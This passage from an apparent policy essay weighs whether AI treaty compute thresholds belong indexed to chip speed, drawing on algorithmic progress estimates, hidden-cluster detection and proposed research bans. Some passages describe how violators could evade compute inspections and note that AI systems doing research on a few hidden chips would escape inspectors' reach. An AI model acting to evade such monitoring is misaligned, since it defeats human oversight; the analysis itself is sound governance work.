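| H100, BF16 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| H100, FP8 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, BF16 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 7.1 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 3.5 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^27 |

The two columns differ because a Rubin draws two and a half times as much power as an H100. A site with 16,250 Rubins would draw about 41 MW, so inspectors using satellites or electricity records would find it more easily than the original 16 MW site. If the purpose is to keep violations equally visible to those methods, the limit for Rubins in FP8 needs to rise about sevenfold, to 7.1 × 10^26, rather than the 18-fold based on chip count. Even that is close to 10^27, the loosest limit in any of the four treaty proposals, and the figure based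 on chip count is well above it.

### Where the argument is weak

The first step is true of treaties between rivals but much less so of ordinary laws. The EU and California apply their thresholds to companies with known data centres and thousands of employees, any of whom could expose a false compute figure, so those laws don't depend on finding hidden buildings. Even in a treaty, an imperfectly verified limit binds the declared data centres, where most of the world's AI chips are. A violator has to give those up and use only the chips it can hide.

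The second step is correct, but an index based on advertised speeds would adjust thresholds too much. With current software, one Rubin does the training work of about seven H100s, whereas peak speeds imply 18. Hidden stocks of older chips also don't get faster.

Whether detection lags behind chip speed depends on the detection method. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. If tracking kept every Rubin out of hidden stocks, a violator would have to use H100s or other older chips. The smallest stock needed for a violation would then stay near its old size, so the threshold would not need to be indexed to hardware.

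The final step assumes that inspectors could find the original stock. They probably could for 10^26 FLOP on H100s, since the site would draw 16 MW. But 10^25 FLOP takes only 1,625 H100s and 10^24 takes 163, and physical detection is unreliable at both sizes. Indexing those limits would leave the stock as hard to find as before. To make a 10^24 limit enforceable by physical detection alone, governments would first have to raise it about 900-fold, to what a 10 MW site of Rubins could do in 180 days.

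Raising a limit reduces violations partly by permitting training runs that were previously banned. The runs that worried the treaty's drafters would still take place, and more developers would be allowed to do them.

### Faster chips do not make a model safer

The main objection to indexing is that the danger comes from the finished model. A run of 10^26 FLOP produces much the same model on 460 Rubins as on 16,250 H100s. If a government had good reason to prohibit that run in 2022, faster chips don't weaken that reason.

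A limit that is too high is also harder to correct than one that is too low. Governments can raise a low limit, though the world will have lost some time and some useful models. If the limit is too high, somebody may already have trained a dangerous model, and lowering the limit will not remove it. Barnett points out that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, that ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and that nobody can prove that every copy is gone. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so governments would have to monitor far smaller clusters to contain it than to prevent its training.

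As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary companies cross a fixed threshold, which is a good reason to reduce needless paperwork. But cheaper computing does not change how large a run can safely be.

### How fast algorithms improve

A fixed number of FLOP can also train a more capable model each year, because researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of capability had halved about every eight months, falling to roughly a third each year. Scher and Thiergart illustrate the rate with a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would have taken about 1,000 two years later.

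Some of the gains behind this average came in large jumps. Scher and colleagues note that, by the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body that tracked the average could have little warning of the next such jump.

Barnett cites later estimates that range from threefold to 60-fold a year. After two years, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^25 at the low end and 3 × 10^22 at the high end. A single Rubin could perform 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a few weeks.

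Some evidence suggests slower progress for small runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the published training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better methods 3.7 times. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The tests leave out anything companies kept secret, and models of that size could only attempt fairly easy questions.

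*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the gap. It finds that many of the measured gains may come from larger training runs rather than a steady flow of new ideas, because some methods save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year over the period. If the paper is right, a low limit would slow algorithmic progress as well as scaling, since developers could no longer reach the sizes at which the best methods save the most compute. A higher limit would give developers more operations and more benefit from each one.

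More recently, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast, so an improvement that used to take a year now takes about seven weeks.

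This doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and the published series does not separate the two effects. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the research accumulated in that time and much larger runs within a few months. If so, part of the steep fall is a one-off. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI says that its test data were limited.

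The older part of the series may matter more for thresholds. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from later stages of training and from letting models reason for longer before answering. A threshold based on pretraining alone would have captured almost none of this progress, though it made the models far more useful and potentially more dangerous.

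None of these sources gives a reliable rate for late 2026. The threefold estimate is reasonable for planning because it lies between the results of the small-scale tests and the highest estimates, but the true rate at the frontier could well be much higher.

### How the two kinds of progress multiply

If the aim is to prevent a certain level of capability, the formula for the number of chips needs another term. Let C be the compute that this capability takes today, and let A be the factor by which algorithms have since improved:

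**N = C / (A × P × u × T)**

A and P are both in the denominator, so their gains multiply. If chips become 1.6 times as fast and algorithms three times as efficient each year, the number of chips needed falls by a factor of 4.8 each year. The table starts with a model that takes 16,250 H100s to train today.

| Yearly improvement | Chips after 2 years | Chips after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips 1.6 times, algorithms unchanged | 6,350 | 2,480 |
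| Algorithms 3 times, chips unchanged | 1,810 | 201 |
| Chips 1.6 times, algorithms 1.9 times | 1,760 | 190 |
| Chips 1.6 times, algorithms 3 times | 705 | 31 |

Even at the slower rate of algorithmic progress, better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed by more than faster chips do. An inspector who accounted only for new hardware would still fall behind.

The formula also shows why no single threshold can serve both aims. To keep the smallest stock of chips that could violate the limit constant, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to rise 1.6-fold a year, reaching 6.6 × 10^26 after four years. To keep the capability of legal models constant, it would have to fall by a factor of three each year, reaching 1.2 × 10^24 over the same period. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of about 530. A developer training at the hardware-indexed limit could by then produce a model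 that would take more than 5 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods.

Leaving the threshold at 10^26 FLOP is a compromise that keeps constant neither the number of chips needed to reach it nor the capability of legal models. The number of chips falls in proportion to gains in chip speed, and developers can train more capable models below the threshold as algorithms improve. But a fixed threshold is simple, and governments don't need to agree on how fast hardware or algorithms are improving.

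### Why Scher and colleagues chose a low limit

Scher and colleagues gave safety far more weight than ease of inspection when they proposed prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP. In a separate post, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they work, explains that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an AI that could automate AI research. Scaling laws don't settle this because they predict loss, not what a model can do in the world, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. The institute compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake.

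It also suggested that the best existing models might be close to some dangerous abilities, which was a reason to set the limit below them. Drafting and ratifying a treaty would take a year or two, and by then a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model. All these considerations favour a lower limit. But a limit that was too low would deny the world useful and safe models, and an even lower one could accidentally catch hobbyists.

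The institute accepts that 100,000 chips performing 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips performing 10^24, but it chose to give this difference little weight. It says that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, the largest the treaty would leave undeclared. It relies instead on the two years such a cluster would need to reach the limit, during which somebody might notice.

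A reader commented on the post that a plan should start from what governments can enforce. If superintelligence turned out to take only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in little more than a day, no inspection agency could stop people from building it, and the plan would have to work without stopping them.

The reply is right about extreme cases and identifies a drawback of low limits. If every honest party stays below 10^24 FLOP and a cheat secretly runs 10 MW of Rubins for 180 days, the cheat could use about 870 times as much compute as anyone else. With a limit near 9 × 10^26 FLOP, the cheat would gain nothing, because everyone could do the same run openly.

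Whether this is an improvement depends on what governments fear. If they mainly fear that a rival will get ahead, a limit they can enforce is better, even if it is high. Scher and colleagues fear the model itself and expect one superintelligence to threaten everyone, whoever builds it. On that view, dozens of legal runs are worse than one secret run of the same size, so a low limit that stops most developers is useful even if it cannot stop all of them.

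The draft treaty lets the parties adjust the thresholds during negotiations or after it takes effect. A technical body handles the details, overseen by an Executive Council that begins with only two members, the United States and China. Each can veto the technical body's decisions, and the Council can adopt changes of its own only if both agree. Having so few decision-makers should allow quick revisions, but either government could block a reduction that better algorithms had made necessary. A limit that fell each year by default, unless both governments agreed to stop it, would avoid that deadlock.

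### Alternatives to indexing

The alternatives keep different things constant, so choosing between them means deciding which kind of deterioration is easiest to live with.

| Rule | What stays constant | What gets worse | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold indexed to chip speed | Smallest violating stock | Legal models become more capable, through both hardware and algorithms | Those who put enforceability first |
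| Fixed threshold, new detection target for each chip generation | Largest legal run in FLOP | Inspectors must find ever smaller stocks | Scher and Thiergart call for wider monitoring |
| Threshold tied to the largest current models | Roughly, the number of models covered | Models just below the threshold grow quickly | California's review process points this way |
| Separate rules for reporting and prohibition | Paperwork for developers; scope of the ban | Regulators see fewer mid-sized runs | An extension of existing two-tier plans |
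| Limits on chip production | Growth of the world's computing power | Ordinary AI use costs more | Barnett supports tracking and few factories, a milder version |
| Limits on research | Capability per FLOP | Scientific freedom | Scher and colleagues; Barnett |

A treaty could leave its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and require the technical body to publish a new detection target, the smallest stock of chips that could violate the threshold, whenever a faster chip appears. The target would by now have fallen from 16,250 chips to 460. Chip makers usually announce speeds months before delivery, so inspectors would have some time to prepare. Scher and Thiergart support the general approach, saying that monitoring must either cover a lot of computing from the start or expand as efficiency improves.

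This avoids raising the legal limit as though larger runs had become safer, but it cannot continue forever. If chips keep getting 1.6 times as fast each year, the target will fall from 460 to 72 chips, a single rack, in about four years. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it is already five chips. Barnett expects covering smaller clusters to make inspections more intrusive, and suggests that limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters might prevent some of the training that developers could otherwise spread across them.

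**Following the largest models.** Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of notable models above a fixed threshold. It estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. Its scenarios differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many developers stay near the frontier.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 | Models released in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute |
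|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | 80 | 528 | 56 |

In the median scenario, a regulator with a fixed threshold would have well over 200 models to supervise by 2030. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would cover only about 11 new models that year. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with the larger number or raise the threshold. The count excludes later versions built on the same base model, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more.

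Even if a threshold were indexed to chip speed, the number of models above it would keep rising. In the median scenario, the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, mostly because companies spend more, while chip speed grows about 1.6-fold.

A threshold that rose with frontier training compute would make violations easier to detect, because it would rise faster than chip speed and the smallest stock of chips able to violate it would grow nearly threefold a year. But a limit of 10^26 FLOP would reach 2 × 10^29 after five years, and models that escaped supervision in the fifth year could be far more capable than any that the law covered in the first. The approach also makes little sense for a ban. If developers obey the ban, the largest model stops growing and so does the limit, while a violation would raise the limit for everyone.

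These problems matter much less for a reporting requirement than for a prohibition. A reporting threshold that rises with the frontier spares small developers and lets regulators concentrate on the most capable models. If it rises too far, regulators can still ask for information about a particular model. A threshold for prohibition should stay fixed or fall, because nobody can reverse a mistake once the model exists.

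Three of the four treaty proposals already have a lower tier for monitoring or licensing and a higher one for prohibition, so lawmakers could give each tier its own rule. But the monitoring threshold has to stay below the prohibited level, or a developer could break the law before having to report anything. Lawmakers are therefore free to raise reporting thresholds mainly where large runs are not banned, as in the EU and California.

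Pachocki proposes limiting a model's loss instead of its training compute. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains the idea, companies would agree on levels of loss and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would not depend on chip speed, and companies could not get around it with better pretraining algorithms.

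A cap on a base model's loss would not limit progress from later training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models whose base models had the same loss (perplexity is another way of expressing it). Their scores on a broad index of capability still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models. If the result applies to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. A loss limit also gives inspectors nothing to look for in a hidden data centre. It could supplement a compute threshold among companies that already disclose their work, but it could not replace one in a treaty.

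Governments could also restrict how many chips the world makes. The limit would have to apply to the chips' total speed, because if chips became 1.6 times as fast each year, the same number made five years from now would add about ten times as much computing power as this year's. Scher and colleagues consider a more drastic version, in which governments would decommission existing chips and the factories and suppliers behind them. A country that abandoned the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond. Scher and colleagues chose to let chips remain so that people could keep using existing AI.

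Barnett recommends milder steps that governments could take before any treaty. Governments would restrict exports of chip-making equipment so that production stays in a few places, require new chips to report their location in order to work, and steer small buyers towards renting computing from large data centres. These measures would slow the spread of hidden chips but would not cap the total supply.

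Rules on hardware don't stop algorithms from improving, so Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that advances general AI capabilities, while exempting work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that without a ban, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor would shrink threefold a year, until ordinary home computers became dangerous. They would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list.

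Compute limits are a weak substitute for such a ban. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or with no more than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no total compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations.

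The catalogue covers published experiments, which are getting larger. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, so limits at those levels might slow research by then. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a stronger case for restricting research compute, using a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, with the same labour, halving compute would slow progress by about 27%, and cutting it to a tenth would slow progress by about 65%.

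Those figures depend on an assumed formula, and researchers short of chips would probably switch to ideas that need fewer chips. Research limits also become much harder to enforce once AI systems do the research, as Barnett warns, because inspectors cannot interview a program that runs on a few hidden chips. A cap on research computing would need units chosen as carefully as those of a training threshold, because a single Rubin is already faster in FP8 than eight H100s.
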